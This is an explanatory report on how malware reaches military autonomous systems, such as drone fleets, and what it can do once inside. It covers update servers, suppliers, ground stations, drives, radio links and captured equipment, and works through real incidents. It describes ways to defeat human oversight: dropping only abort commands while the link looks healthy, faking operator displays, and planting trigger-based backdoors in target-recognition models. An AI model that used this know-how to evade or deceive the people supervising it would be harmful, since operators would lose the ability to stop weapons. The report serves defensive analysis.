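# Malware in military autonomous systems: how it gets in, what it can do, and how design and human control limit it

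## What is a military autonomous system, and what counts as malware in one?

A military autonomous system is a military vehicle or weapon that, once activated, performs a task without step-by-step human direction. The term covers drones, ground vehicles, boats and some missiles. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) calls any system autonomous if it performs its task on its own after activation, including everyday devices such as toasters and thermostats. A military autonomous system need not carry a weapon or contain artificial intelligence. An uncrewed boat that brings ammunition ashore qualifies, as does a missile that searches for a radar to hit.

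Military autonomous systems run on software, so an enemy can attack that software as well as shoot at the systems. Malware is software that someone places in a system to make it act against its owner's intentions. For a military system, those intentions include where it flies, what it reports and whom it fires on.

Armed forces want large numbers of these systems. In October 2026 the acting US Army secretary told the Army to speed up fielding of autonomous artillery and missiles, combat vehicles, resupply boats, and systems for breaching obstacles and reconnaissance, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The US Air Force hopes to field at least 1,000 Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that would strike, scout, jam and act as decoys for piloted fighters, according to Military Times' *US Air Force's CCA program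 advances with auto flying software integration* (2026).

### One mission, computer by computer

This report uses a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 uncrewed aircraft with six munitions each, several ground stations and one update server. The fleet is only an example, and nothing that happens to it is evidence about a real weapon. Its size is close to what the US Air Force hopes for, which keeps calculations about it at a believable scale. Militaries publish little about how weapons in service are wired, and what outsiders know of the layout comes mostly from research aircraft and public demonstrations.

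One of the aircraft is to find and destroy a mobile enemy radar. The work starts well before takeoff, at the update server, the computer that the manufacturer or the military uses to distribute new software. The server sends a new version of the planning program to the ground stations and new onboard software for the aircraft. Every other computer in the fleet accepts what the server sends, so it is an attractive target. In 2026, hackers hid malware in an update to a German drone maker's flight-planning software (Udinmwen, 2026, *Hackers slipped malware into a German drone maker's software update*).

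The ground station is the set of computers from which people plan missions for the aircraft, command it and monitor it. Planners use it to set the search area, the kinds of target they allow and the time by which the aircraft must turn back. The radio link carries these instructions and other commands to the aircraft, and carries position reports, status and pictures back.

Two computers on board split the work. *Briefcase Full of Proofs* (Collins Aerospace, 2020) describes the split in a demonstration aircraft. The ground station sends a request, the mission computer turns it into a flight plan, and the flight control computer works out the guidance commands that keep the aircraft on the current leg of that plan. The work is split because steering has to happen in real time, without pauses, which a small dedicated processor does well, while planning, communication and image processing need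 a bigger machine. *SMACCM*, Trustworthy Systems' account of a project for the US defence research agency DARPA, describes a research quadcopter with this layout, in which the larger board handled communications with the ground.

The split matters for malware because the mission computer handles most of the traffic with the outside world and tends to run a lot of general-purpose software. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) says that flight software on drones in general relies on supporting programs such as the Linux operating system, each of which gives an attacker more code to target. Much of this software comes from outside firms. For instance, DefenseScoop reported that General Atomics is integrating mission software from Collins Aerospace with the flight control system of its own combat drone. *Assured Autonomy* (2020), a report by Topcu, Bliss and colleagues on three expert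 workshops, concluded that autonomous systems inherit the vulnerabilities of their components.

Over the search area, the sensors become the main source of data. A satellite-navigation receiver gives the position, a camera takes pictures, and another receiver picks up radar emissions. The mission computer passes the pictures and emissions to the target-recognition model, a trained AI model that returns a label (such as "radar vehicle") and a degree of confidence. Scharre describes a hypothetical radar-hunting drone that could then send the target data, perhaps with an image, to distant controllers, who would check the target and its surroundings. If they approved, the drone would launch a missile at that radar only. Suppose the example aircraft works this way. The approval arrives over the radio link, the mission computer sends an order to the weapon-release mechanism, and one of six munitions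 drops.

When the aircraft returns, the ground crew copies its logs and footage to the ground station. Engineers use them to improve the software, which goes out again through the update server. So data also flows back up the chain, from an aircraft that has spent hours in enemy airspace to the network that supplies software to the other 999 aircraft.

### Who can stop the machine, and when

The aircraft in this mission waited for a person, but it could have acted without waiting. Scharre distinguishes three modes of control by what a person can do once a machine starts to go wrong.

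In semi-autonomous operation, the machine performs a task, then stops and waits for approval before it continues. People often call this having a human "in the loop". Users of Anduril's Altius drone reportedly operate it this way, with an operator making the final decision to engage or abort after the drone finds a possible target. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* takes this from a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, so the evidence comes from the manufacturer.

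In supervised operation, the machine carries on unless a person stops it, and the human is said to be "on the loop". Anduril has marketed the Altius as able to run a whole mission itself while an operator watches and can step in. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires that the operator of such a system be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

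In fully autonomous operation, nobody can intervene in time. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon from the early 1990s, circles over a wide area for more than two and a half hours, searches for radar emissions and dives into the source. Its operators know roughly where enemy radars may be, but the weapon selects which one to attack. The V2U, a munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator, though that account comes from Ukrainian intelligence, one side in the war.

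A weapon that nobody can call back can still count as semi-autonomous under the US military's definition. The American HARM missile, like the Harpy, attacks radars and needs nothing from its operator after launch. But it flies for about four and a half minutes, and the crew has to fire it at a known or likely radar. The directive treats such a missile as semi-autonomous because a person has selected the target. Scharre's scheme classifies a weapon by whether it stops and waits for a person's approval, while the directive classifies it by who picks the target. The two mostly agree if one treats each HARM launch as the moment of approval.

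The Altius can serve as an example of two modes because the modes describe how people use a weapon at least as much as what it can do. Just Security attributed the Altius's restriction to a mixture of system design and operating procedure. Where only a software setting makes a drone wait for approval, an attacker who uses malware to alter that software could, in principle, change the drone's mode.

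Supervision also works only if the supervisor has enough time to intervene. Scharre compares the supervisor to a driver whose self-driving car is moving at highway speed in dense traffic. The driver can grab the wheel, but if his attention has wandered, his control is an illusion. To use invented numbers for the example fleet, if a supervisor needs twenty seconds to notice a wrong target and send the stop command, and the aircraft releases a munition every five seconds, it will have released four of its six munitions before the command arrives. Scharre uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a failing system can do before a person can correct or stop it. If the enemy jams the radio link, no stop command arrives, so a supervised aircraft becomes fully autonomous unless its designers have made it break off when it loses contact.

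US policy does not forbid the third mode. Horowitz (2025) complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials and commentators keep citing a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. By July 2026 the White House had ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. The press had not reported a revised text by early December, so this report uses the 2023 definitions.

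### Telling malware from everything else that goes wrong

A drone that bombs the wrong hill looks much the same from the ground whatever the cause. The Department of Defense's list of possible causes of weapon failure has separate entries for malfunctions, coding errors, cyber-attacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing and decoys. A useful test for malware is whether someone has put hostile code, or hostile changes to existing code, into one of the fleet's computers.

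Jamming does not meet that test. A jammer drowns out the radio link or navigation signal with noise, so the aircraft loses contact or can't determine its position, but its software is unchanged when the jamming stops. Spoofing does not meet the test either, because the enemy sends false signals that look genuine, and intact software processes them as it was designed to.

Sensor inputs crafted to fool a recognition model are related to malware but are not malware themselves. Scharre describes an experiment in which image-recognition networks identified patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals or objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence. An enemy who painted a similar pattern on a truck would not have altered the drone. But if the enemy tampered with the model's training so that it misbehaves on a chosen trigger, the backdoored model counts as malware, because the hostile part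 is inside the drone.

An accidental software flaw is not malware, though an enemy who learns of one may use it to get malware into the system. Scharre, citing a retired Air Force general's remarks on television, describes how eight American F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific and their onboard computers shut down. Testing had missed how crossing the date line would affect the software.

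Three cases show where the boundary gets difficult.

In GPS spoofing, the enemy transmits a false navigation signal. The aircraft calculates its position as, say, ten kilometres west of where it really is, and flies to the wrong place. This alone is not malware, because the aircraft's software is unchanged. Spoofing involves malware only if the signal also exploits a flaw in the receiver to deliver the enemy's own instructions and make the receiver run them.

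Suppose the aircraft receives a flight plan with altered waypoints and follows it. A flight plan is data, not a program, so we need to know how the waypoints were changed to tell whether malware was involved. A planner may have mistyped them, an intruder may have edited the file by hand, or malware in the ground station may be altering every plan sent from it. In the last case, the fleet is infected through its ground station but the aircraft is not, so cleaning the aircraft won't stop it from receiving altered plans.

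An intruder with a stolen operator password can log in and send the aircraft home or somewhere more harmful. Each command is valid and each computer handles it as designed, so the attack involves no malware and a search for hostile code would find nothing. If the intruder also uses the session to install software that remains after the operator changes the password, that software is malware.

Spoofing and stolen passwords are still dangerous. The directive uses a wider phrase, "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system", and a commander has to worry about everything it covers. But the remedies differ. A second means of navigation helps against a false signal but not against a rewritten flight plan. Unlike a jammer, malware can also remain after the enemy has gone, copy itself from one machine to the next, and lie dormant.

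### An adversary with time

A state differs from a criminal most in its willingness to wait. A gang that breaks into computers for money needs to make some fairly soon, and it can move on if one victim is too hard. A state that expects to fight a particular country is interested in that country's weapons and can't substitute an easier target. Claims about the other differences are largely inferred from opportunity and motive, because there is little public evidence of state attacks on weapons.

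Olejnik concedes in *The Risk of Cyberattacks on Weapons Systems* that weapons are hard to reach. He cites a report from the French military academy at Saint-Cyr, which attributes their protection to few points of entry and unusual technology that outsiders do not know. In a war, outsiders can learn that technology because drones crash and munitions fail to explode, often on enemy ground. A state that collects them can take its time studying the software and test attacks without alerting anyone when they fail. If the example fleet loses a single aircraft this way, the enemy has a copy of the software running on the other 999.

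A state can also prepare for years, for instance by working its way into a supplier long before the weapon enters service. Olejnik cites a US Defense Science Board report that mentions possible but unsuccessful attempts to insert something malicious into critical weapons, though these remain unconfirmed. In a better-known civilian case in 2017, a fake update to Ukrainian accounting software infected computers in at least 65 countries. According to *Producent dronów dla armii Niemiec i Ukrainy zaatakowany. Flota dronów uziemiona* in Rzeczpospolita, the alleged culprit was Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU. The case is evidence of what a state may be willing to do through a trusted supplier, but it doesn't show that any state has done this to a weapon.

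Finally, a state can hold an attack back until war. Malware that grounds a fleet in peacetime alerts the owner, who can then repair the fleet and perhaps has a reason to retaliate. The same malware might affect the outcome of an invasion if it were used on the first night. Waiting is risky, though, because any routine update may close the flaw the attack depends on, and some states will prefer to use the attack while it works. Olejnik notes that outsiders do not know whether militaries are building the means to hack each other's weapons. A fleet that has flown for five years without trouble may still carry malware that its makers are saving for a war, and nobody can tell from the flight record whether it does.

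## How does malware reach a military autonomous system?

Every computer in the example fleet has to accept something from outside. Ground stations install updates, aircraft load flight plans and answer radio messages, and mechanics fit replacement parts. Malware gets in disguised as one of these inputs or carried by one, so each path depends on trust that the owner can't simply withdraw. Refusing all updates, for example, would keep out malicious ones but leave the fleet with every flaw it had on delivery.

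Some paths give malware deeper access to a system than others, and some let a single successful attack reach more machines. The amount of public evidence about each path also varies greatly.

### The manufacturer and its update server

A drone's owner usually can't inspect the maker's software line by line, so it trusts software that comes from the maker. An attacker who controls the maker's update server can exploit that trust by sending malware under the name of a known program. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through a trusted supplier's product, component or update. The attacker doesn't have to break into a military network, because the owner's computers accept the malware as an update from the maker.

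The access this gives depends on what the server supplies. In the example fleet, it supplies both the planning program and the onboard software, so one bad file could reach every ground station and all 1,000 aircraft. If it supplied only the planning program, the malware would stop at the ground stations unless it found another way onto the aircraft.

A compromised server can make an aircraft misbehave only if the file reaches the customer, a person or an automated process installs it, the hostile code runs, and that code changes something the aircraft depends on. News reports tend to treat these steps as one, but they need to be separated in the one known case of an attacker targeting a military drone maker's updates.

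### Quantum Systems, October and November 2026

In 2026, hackers tampered with a software update from Quantum Systems, a drone maker near Munich that supplies the German, Spanish, Dutch and Ukrainian armed forces. The company makes the Vector, an uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft that the Bundeswehr (Germany's armed forces) calls the Falke. Operators plan the Vector's flights with QBase, the company's ground-control and mission-planning program.

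The company published a statement on the evening of 12 November. In the passages quoted by The Insider (2026), it said it had identified a security incident in late October, an internal investigation had found an active attack by hostile actors, and its staff had contained the threat together with the authorities. It also said its drones posed no risk to the people using them. RBC-Ukraine's *Хакеры проникли в сети Quantum Systems* (2026) adds from the same statement that the company had reported the incident to the relevant agencies and was investigating with them and with internal and external specialists. dpa-AFX's *Generalstaatsanwalt ermittelt nach Cyberattacke auf Drohnenfirma Quantum* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose what the attackers were after.

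At first Quantum Systems would not discuss the grounding either, telling the Financial Times, which broke the story, that it did not comment on individual customers' operations. A day later, according to Mackenzie's Reuters report, *Quantum Systems says grounded German military drones flying again after cyberattack*, a spokesperson said that the Bundeswehr had grounded its Quantum drones as a precaution, that no other customer had done so, and that the whole fleet was flying again.

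The company has confirmed an attack and a grounding, but all public information about the malicious QBase update comes from unnamed sources.

The Financial Times relied on three sources, according to Antena 3's *Startup-ul de 7 miliarde de euro care produce drone pentru Ucraina*. Two people familiar with the situation said that the Bundeswehr had stopped using Quantum's drones and that this had kept the company out of a recent military exercise. The third source said that Quantum had told its customers about a malicious update file sent out through the QBase update server. If that is right, the account of the update began with Quantum's own warning, which would make it much more reliable than an outsider's guess, though the public still has it second-hand.

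Der Spiegel's report relied on security sources, according to TRT Haber's *Alman İHA üreticisi Quantum Systems'e siber saldırı* (2026). According to RMF24's *Flota niemieckiej armii była uziemiona. Cyberatak na producenta dronów* (2026), the intruders broke into the company's network and placed a program on its internal servers that posed as a legitimate QBase update. The update then went out to servers belonging to the Bundeswehr and other customers, though not directly to any drones. Controllers there noticed the unplanned update, and the Bundeswehr grounded all the company's aircraft.

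AFP's *Le fabricant allemand de drones Quantum Systems visé par une cyberattaque* (2026) cites a source close to the case who gave a similar account of the route but said that only the Bundeswehr had been affected and that Quantum's drones elsewhere had kept flying. The two accounts are consistent if the file reached several customers and only the Bundeswehr stopped flying, but not if "affected" means that the file arrived. Ukraine is the customer with the most to lose, and Antena 3 says it is unclear whether the attack affected the company's operations there.

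The accounts also differ on who noticed the update. RMF24 says controllers at the customers did, and TechRadar's *Hackers try to plant malware into Ukraine-bound drones* likewise credits security checks on the customers' side. TecnoAndroid says the unscheduled update raised the alarm inside the company. Another AFP dispatch, published as El Comercio's *Fabricante alemán de drones que suministra a Ucrania denuncia un ciberataque*, says the German forces suspended flights after being told of the incident. These may all describe parts of one exchange, in which a customer asked about a strange update and the company looked into it and then warned everyone else, but nobody has confirmed that.

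Who caught the update matters to anyone deciding where to put defences. If Bundeswehr staff caught it, a customer's checks worked after the manufacturer's had failed. If the company caught it, its customers had accepted a malicious file without noticing and relied on the firm the attackers had just broken into to warn them.

In Der Spiegel's account, the update's timing gave it away. A more patient attacker could hide the malware inside an update that customers were expecting. Attackers did this in 2020 to SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software. Their code went out in routine updates that carried the company's valid digital signature, and up to 18,000 customers installed them.

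No account reports an infected aircraft. TechRadar says that the malware did not reach the drones, and TecnoAndroid says it is unclear how many users installed the update. The public evidence supports the claim that the malware reached the customer, but doesn't establish whether it ever ran. The company bases its assurance that its drones are safe on the measures it took and on "the characteristics of the incident", which it has not described. That assurance may well be justified, but outsiders can't check it.

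Nobody has officially named the attacker. AFP's source said that clues seemed to point to Russia but that nobody could prove it at this stage. The dispatch in El Comercio reported the clues without that caveat. The prosecutor general's office in Bamberg has opened a criminal investigation against persons unknown, which its cybercrime unit is running with the Bavarian state police. The Süddeutsche Zeitung, cited by dpa-AFX, reported that the military counterintelligence service, the domestic intelligence service and the Federal Office for Information Security are also investigating. The defence ministry told the Financial Times that, for security reasons, it gives no information about the readiness of its weapons.

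The attack grounded a military fleet for some days, although on the public evidence no aircraft was infected. The Bundeswehr could not be sure of that at the time, so it was reasonable to stop flying until it was sure.

### Other attacks on the firms that supply drone software

An attacker can abuse the same trust without getting into the manufacturer's server. CubePilot is an Australian company that makes drone autopilots, and its products are used in surveying, agriculture, defence and government. On 24 July 2026 an intruder took control of the company's domain name system (DNS) settings, according to SC Media's *CubePilot hit by DNS hijacking attack, warns of potential credential theft* (2026). These settings direct internet traffic to its site, and whoever controls them can send visitors to a different machine without touching the real one.

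The intruder also obtained TLS certificates for all the company's subdomains. Browsers check these certificates to confirm that they have reached the real site, so customers could have sent their passwords to the attacker's machine without any warning. CubePilot regained control the same day, had the certificates revoked, took its services offline and reported the attack.

The more serious worry was firmware, the software stored in a device to run its basic functions. Customers download CubePilot's firmware and install it on the autopilot. CubePilot told them not to install anything downloaded on 24 or 25 July until it had checked its published files, and said that earlier downloads were safe. CubePilot itself reported the hijacking, but TecnoAndroid notes that nobody has confirmed any tampering with the firmware. Malware in the firmware would have run on the flight control computer, which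 controls the aircraft's movements more directly than a planning program like QBase does.

Two cases come from the Russian side of the war in Ukraine, and both involve consumer drones made by the Chinese company DJI. Russian forces replace the drones' firmware with a modified version before using them in combat. People mostly fly these drones by hand, so many don't meet the definition of a military autonomous system, but software reaches them in a similar way.

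In the first case, Ukraine's military intelligence agency announced on 8 February 2024 that it had caused a mass failure of the program the Russians used for reflashing drones. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Rashists Suffer ― a Large-Scale Failure of Drone Control Software* (2024) says that the program also let operators send video to a command post and fly a drone from a computer, and that its web servers ran a system for telling friend from foe. According to the agency's account, relayed by Espreso (2024), the servers stopped working, so the system treated all the software as "foreign" and refused it access. As described, the attack disabled servers that the software needed, without putting anything hostile in any drone. This account is only a claim, because its sole source is the attacker, in the middle of a war.

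The second case is better evidence because the victims admitted it. In 2025 the Russian developers of a drone firmware called "1001" said that unidentified hackers had broken into the servers that distribute it, shown false messages on operators' screens and then disabled the system. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reports that the developers send the firmware from a remote server to laptops at drone service centres, where staff install it, instead of offering it for public download. The developers claimed that around 200,000 drones had received it by March of that year.

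With access to that server, the intruders might have put malware into the firmware itself. The developers called this extremely unlikely but still told operators to disconnect their laptops. They later checked the firmware that had gone onto drones in the week before the attack and found no changes, according to an analysis from Tufts University. This is some evidence against tampering, but the developers were checking their own firmware, and the check as described went back only a week. The intruders' decision to disable the servers also makes a secret backdoor seem less likely, since it prompted a check that could have exposed one.

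A break-in at a drone maker does not necessarily reach its drones. In 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence and two volunteer hacker groups said they had attacked Gaskar, a Russian drone manufacturer. They claimed to have paralysed its accounting systems, production software and internet services, according to teiss' *Ukrainian hackers claim disruptive cyberattack on key Russian drone supplier*. If true, that might delay new drones, but it would not affect those already delivered. Many attacks on the industry may be milder. Fromm's Süddeutsche Zeitung report, *Ein Cyberangriff, der viele Fragen aufwirft*, cites an unnamed person in the industry who described most attacks on German drone makers' computers as "low-threshold operations", which are small but targeted attempts at disruption.

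### Components from other suppliers

CubePilot's autopilots are components that other firms build into their own drones. A drone maker that buys an autopilot, a camera or a radio module trusts that the part does what its specification says and nothing more. The maker can test whether a camera takes good pictures, but it is far harder to establish that the camera's firmware has no hidden function, particularly one that stays inactive until a later signal. The problem is worse for a trained target-recognition model bought from an outside firm, because even its developers can't determine everything it will do by inspecting it.

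The malware's access depends on which part carries it. Malware in the autopilot would control the steering from the start. Malware in a camera could at first send the mission computer only what it accepts from a camera, and would have to exploit a flaw to get further. In either case, the malware is in the aircraft from the day it is assembled, and wiping the mission computer would not remove it.

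There is good official evidence that parts of unknown origin end up in military equipment. In 2012, the US Senate's Armed Services Committee reported finding about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit electronic parts in the military supply chain over two years, involving more than a million parts. Counterfeiters typically re-mark old chips and sell them as new to make money, and the committee was describing unreliable parts, not hostile code. Its findings show that a bad part can get past buyers, but not that an enemy state has used this to plant malware. The evidence on planted malware is limited to tests, including those in which DARPA's hired attackers started from a research aircraft's camera, and unconfirmed attempts that the US Defense Science Board mentioned.

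### Ground stations, and the drives people plug into them

An aircraft has to trust its ground station because its legitimate orders come from there. Malware on the ground station can alter the aircraft's flight plans and copy whatever the aircraft sends back. It may also be able to change the aircraft's own software, depending on whether the ground station is allowed to install any.

An attacker also has more ways into a ground station than into an aircraft. The station's computers are fairly ordinary, often run ordinary operating systems, and are used by people all day. An attacker may get in through a poisoned update, as at Quantum Systems, a deceptive email, a stolen password or a link to a less protected network. In 2022, Ukraine accused Russian hackers of targeting Delta, its battlefield coordination platform, with malware built to steal information. Delta combines live drone data with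 data from satellites and cameras, so although it is not a ground station, it has much the same appeal for a spy. The Record reports that Ukrainian officials said they had stopped that campaign while it was still in preparation, and that attacks on Delta were continuing.

Because of these risks, armed forces often keep such computers off the internet. Maps, software and mission videos still have to get in and out, so people carry them on portable drives. Staff trust a drive because it is approved and came from a colleague, but it bypasses the separation from the internet every time someone plugs it in.

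The best-known example comes from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, from which American crews flew Predator and Reaper drones over Afghanistan and elsewhere. In October 2011 Wired reported that a virus had infected the base's drone cockpits and was recording the pilots' keystrokes. It kept coming back after technicians wiped it off the machines, but missions continued throughout. Wired's unnamed sources believed it had spread on the removable hard drives that crews used to load map updates and carry mission videos between computers. They did not know whether anyone had introduced it on purpose.

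The US Air Force then confirmed the infection but disputed how serious it was. It said it had found the malware on a portable hard drive approved for transferring information between systems. It described the malware as a common nuisance that stole login details, not a keystroke logger. The infected computers belonged to a support network separate from the system pilots used to fly the aircraft, and the pilots had never lost the ability to fly safely.

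Even by the Air Force's milder account, Creech is the clearest public case of malware inside a military drone unit's own computers. The accounts of its origin suggest that the infection was not a planned attack. If common criminal malware could get into a separated network by accident and come back after repeated cleaning, a state could presumably do the same deliberately. The case is much weaker evidence that malware could reach the aircraft. If the Air Force is right, the separation between the support network and the flight controls held, although nothing suggests that this malware was built to cross it. Crews fly the Predator and Reaper remotely, so the incident is relevant to autonomous systems only because they need ground stations too.

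Maintenance equipment can carry malware directly to the aircraft. A technician's laptop or drive connects to one aircraft after another, often with permission to replace their software because maintenance requires it, so one infected laptop could infect a whole squadron. Each laptop in the Russian service centres reflashes many drones, which may be why the developers wanted those laptops disconnected. Malware can also spread from aircraft to maintenance equipment, for example when a clean drive collects logs from an infected aircraft.

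William Lynn, then the US deputy defence secretary, wrote in 2010 that a foreign intelligence agency's malware had spread through classified and unclassified military networks from an infected flash drive in a laptop at a base in the Middle East. The attack reached office and command networks, not weapons. Tests suggest that malware could also pass from a drive to an aircraft, and DARPA's tests included an attack from a USB device.

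### The radio link

The radio link is the only path an enemy can use without getting near a supplier, a base or a technician. The aircraft accepts messages that have the right format and, if it was carefully designed, the right cryptographic key. As with a spoofed navigation signal, a message delivers malware only if it exploits a flaw in the software that reads it. Encryption helps only partly, because some software has to process each message before checking whether it is genuine, and the flaw may be in that software.

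An attack by radio first compromises the radio module or the mission computer, and must then reach the aircraft's deeper systems from there. It is useful in wartime because the attacker can start it whenever an aircraft comes within range. But the attacker needs an unrepaired flaw, a transmitter in the right place and an aircraft with its receiver on, and an autonomous aircraft can fly for long stretches with its receiver off. Unless the malware can spread by itself, the attacker also gains only one aircraft at a time, whereas compromising an update server might give access to 1,000.

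In 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed that an attacker can take over a civilian vehicle through its wireless connection. From miles away, they broke into a Jeep through its mobile-phone link, rewrote the firmware of a chip in its entertainment system, and used the chip to send commands to the parts that controlled the engine and brakes. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The car's designers had not expected a state to attack it, and a military radio link should be much harder to break into.

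The Wall Street Journal reported in 2009 that militants in Iraq had used cheap commercial software to record video from American Predator drones, because the video link was unencrypted. The militants only intercepted the video and did not plant malware. The episode is evidence that a major military left a drone's radio link unprotected for years, which makes it more believable that malware could get in through such a link, but it doesn't show that anyone has done this.

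### Captured equipment

An enemy that captures an aircraft may get its cryptographic keys as well as a copy of its software. If every aircraft in the example fleet used the same key, the enemy could then send messages that the other 999 would accept as genuine, or pose as an aircraft when talking to a ground station. If the owner had instead given each aircraft its own key, it could cancel the captured key and keep operating the rest of the fleet.

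In December 2011, Iran displayed a largely intact American RQ-170 reconnaissance drone it had captured, and it has since shown aircraft of the same shape, which is evidence that it copied the airframe. The idea that someone could use a captured aircraft to build malware against the rest of its fleet is inferred only from the opportunity that a capture provides.

Captured equipment can also infect the captor's computers. Soldiers who recover an enemy drone want to know where it came from and what it recorded, so they connect it to a computer, believing it is now harmless. Some Ukrainian drones reportedly carry malware designed to exploit this. An armed force that plans to reuse captured drones is more exposed because it must routinely connect them to its own ground equipment.

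### Which paths have real cases behind them

The strongest recent case involves an update server, though the evidence for it is uneven. Quantum Systems confirmed that hostile actors attacked it, but the evidence for a malicious update comes from several unnamed sources who broadly agree. The evidence for ground stations and portable drives is the infection at Creech, which the Air Force confirmed. The evidence for components consists of counterfeits and tests, and the evidence for the radio link consists of tests on civilian machines. The claim that someone who captures an aircraft could infect the rest of its fleet is still supported only by argument. None of the incidents described here involves a confirmed infection of a military aircraft's onboard computers.

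Public cases are a poor guide to which paths are most dangerous. The supplier cases became public largely because the supplier had many customers to warn. CubePilot had to tell drone builders not to flash its firmware, the Russian developers had to reach service centres, and the Financial Times' source described a message from Quantum to its customers. Antena 3, reporting on the Financial Times story, called the attack a rare public example and said that the defence industry tries to keep such breaches hidden. A military that found malware in a chip or a radio module would have nobody outside to warn and good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of public cases for those paths is weak evidence that no attacks have happened.

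The update server deserves attention first because attackers have targeted it more than once, and it is the path by which one successful attack can reach the whole fleet.

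## What can malware do once it is inside?

Malware running on one of the fleet's computers can do whatever that computer can do. The harm depends on which function the attacker corrupts, and the chance of stopping it depends largely on what the operator sees.

The best evidence about real weapons comes from official tests. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes testers who played the enemy against major weapons in development. They took control relatively easily and went largely undetected. In one case, two people needed an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to control it fully, according to Federal Times' *Are Pentagon weapons systems vulnerable to cyberattacks*. The audit covered weapons in general, not autonomous ones specifically, and The Intercept's *An Entire Generation of American Weapons Is Wide Open to Hackers*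 (2018) notes that the testers often exploited basic faults such as poor passwords. The results are therefore good evidence of what an intruder can change, although the testers' methods are a poor guide to malware.

### What an attacker can corrupt, and what the operator would see

To corrupt sensing, an attacker must control either a sensor's own processor or the software that handles its readings. The rest of the system can then work correctly and still produce a wrong result. Fortune (2015) reported that the security researchers Runa Sandvik and Michael Auger had demonstrated something close to this on a $13,000 rifle whose computerised scope helps the shooter aim. AllOutdoor's *TrackingPoint Smart Rifle Hacked* reports that after they changed one number in the rifle's software, the weight of the bullet, the next shot landed 2.5 feet to the left, in the bullseye of a different target.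 A false wind speed could also shift the aim. Malware in the example aircraft's camera might remove a vehicle from the image, so that the operator would see an empty field.

Malware that controls the mission computer can change the aircraft's route, because that computer supplies the flight plan. The operator would see the aircraft leave its route on the map, unless the malware also falsified the position reports, but even an accurate map would reveal little about the cause. In late 2022, reconnaissance drones that Quantum Systems had supplied to Ukraine began to crash on their way back from missions, according to Wirtualna Polska's *Ukraińskie drony nagle zaczęły spadać na ziemię. Niemcy rozwiązali zagadkę*. The company's engineers worked out that Russian jamming had cut the drones off from their navigation satellites. Malware that corrupted navigation could have looked the same to the operators.

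To change which targets the aircraft picks, an attacker must alter the recognition model, the confidence it has to reach, or the list of permitted targets. The operator would then see the label "radar vehicle" on something else. If the aircraft sends a picture and waits for approval, the operator may notice the error, so the attacker must also falsify the picture or hope that the operator trusts the label. Federal Times reports that some of the flaws found in the American tests would let an attacker affect missile targeting.

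An attacker who controls the radio module, or the software that runs it, can cut communication. The operator would see a lost connection, as with jamming. With fuller control of that software, the attacker could let routine messages through and drop only the command to abort. The link would look healthy to the operator, but the aircraft would not abort when commanded. Malware could also send the aircraft's pictures and positions to the enemy, and the operator might see no sign of this.

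Malware that controls the mission computer can release a munition if the release mechanism obeys any order from that computer. If the mechanism also needs a signal from a separate circuit, the attacker must control that circuit too. Sandvik and Auger could stop the rifle from firing but couldn't fire it, because firing required a physical pull of the trigger. An operator whose aircraft failed to release a munition would probably suspect a mechanical fault. An unwanted release is harder to miss, provided the munitions count on the screen is correct.

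An attacker can falsify that count, and everything else the operator reads, either on the aircraft before it sends its reports or on the ground station that displays them. AFCEA reported that one American test team took over the operators' terminals, watched their screens in real time and could manipulate the system. Another displayed a message telling operators to insert two quarters to continue. Control of reporting does little damage by itself, but it can hide the corruption of every other function, so an attack that has to last longer than a few minutes will usually need it.

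### Why disabling an aircraft takes less control than steering it

In *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, Assante and Lee (2015) judge that simply disrupting the computers that run power grids and factories is "significantly easier" than manipulating them to produce a planned effect. This is expert opinion rather than a measurement, but there is a logical reason for it.

Tantawy (2021), in *Automated Malware Design for Cyber Physical Systems*, explains why with a pump that should stop when its tank runs low. An attacker can switch the pump off at almost any time, because the tank is nearly always full enough for the pump to be running. To damage the pump, the attacker has to keep it running while the tank is low, and so must wait for the level to drop or make it drop. Similarly, malware that blocks weapon release on the example aircraft works on every mission, while malware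 that releases a munition onto friendly troops works only if the aircraft is armed, in the air and within reach of them, and nothing else in the chain of approvals stops it.

An intruder may disable a system by accident, because it can fail in many ways. Assante and Lee warn that just searching an industrial network for connected devices can make communication cards fail, and AFCEA reports that a simple scan affected parts of some American weapon systems. An attacker who wants to steer an aircraft has to avoid such accidents and keep several false readings consistent with one another, and should preferably rehearse on an identical machine.

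The TRISIS malware shows that an ambitious attack may only cause a shutdown. It infected a safety controller, a device meant to prevent accidents, at a plant in Saudi Arabia. Dragos, an industrial security firm, says the attackers wanted to remove the safety functions and kill people, but the plant shut down and lost production instead. The shutdown is better established than the motive, which Dragos presumably inferred from the malware's target.

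When an attacker disables a system, people notice. Tantawy points out that a stoppage spreads quickly to connected parts, and hiding it would mean faking many readings at once. Being noticed is a big problem for a saboteur in peacetime, but much less of one for a state that has saved the attack for the start of a war.

### Code that waits for a trigger

Dormant code is malware that does nothing until a chosen condition, the trigger, occurs. The trigger might be a date, a region or a particular combination of readings. Until then, an infected aircraft flies, aims and reports correctly because its ordinary software controls it. The aircraft can therefore pass the acceptance tests a military runs to check that a new system does what the contract requires.

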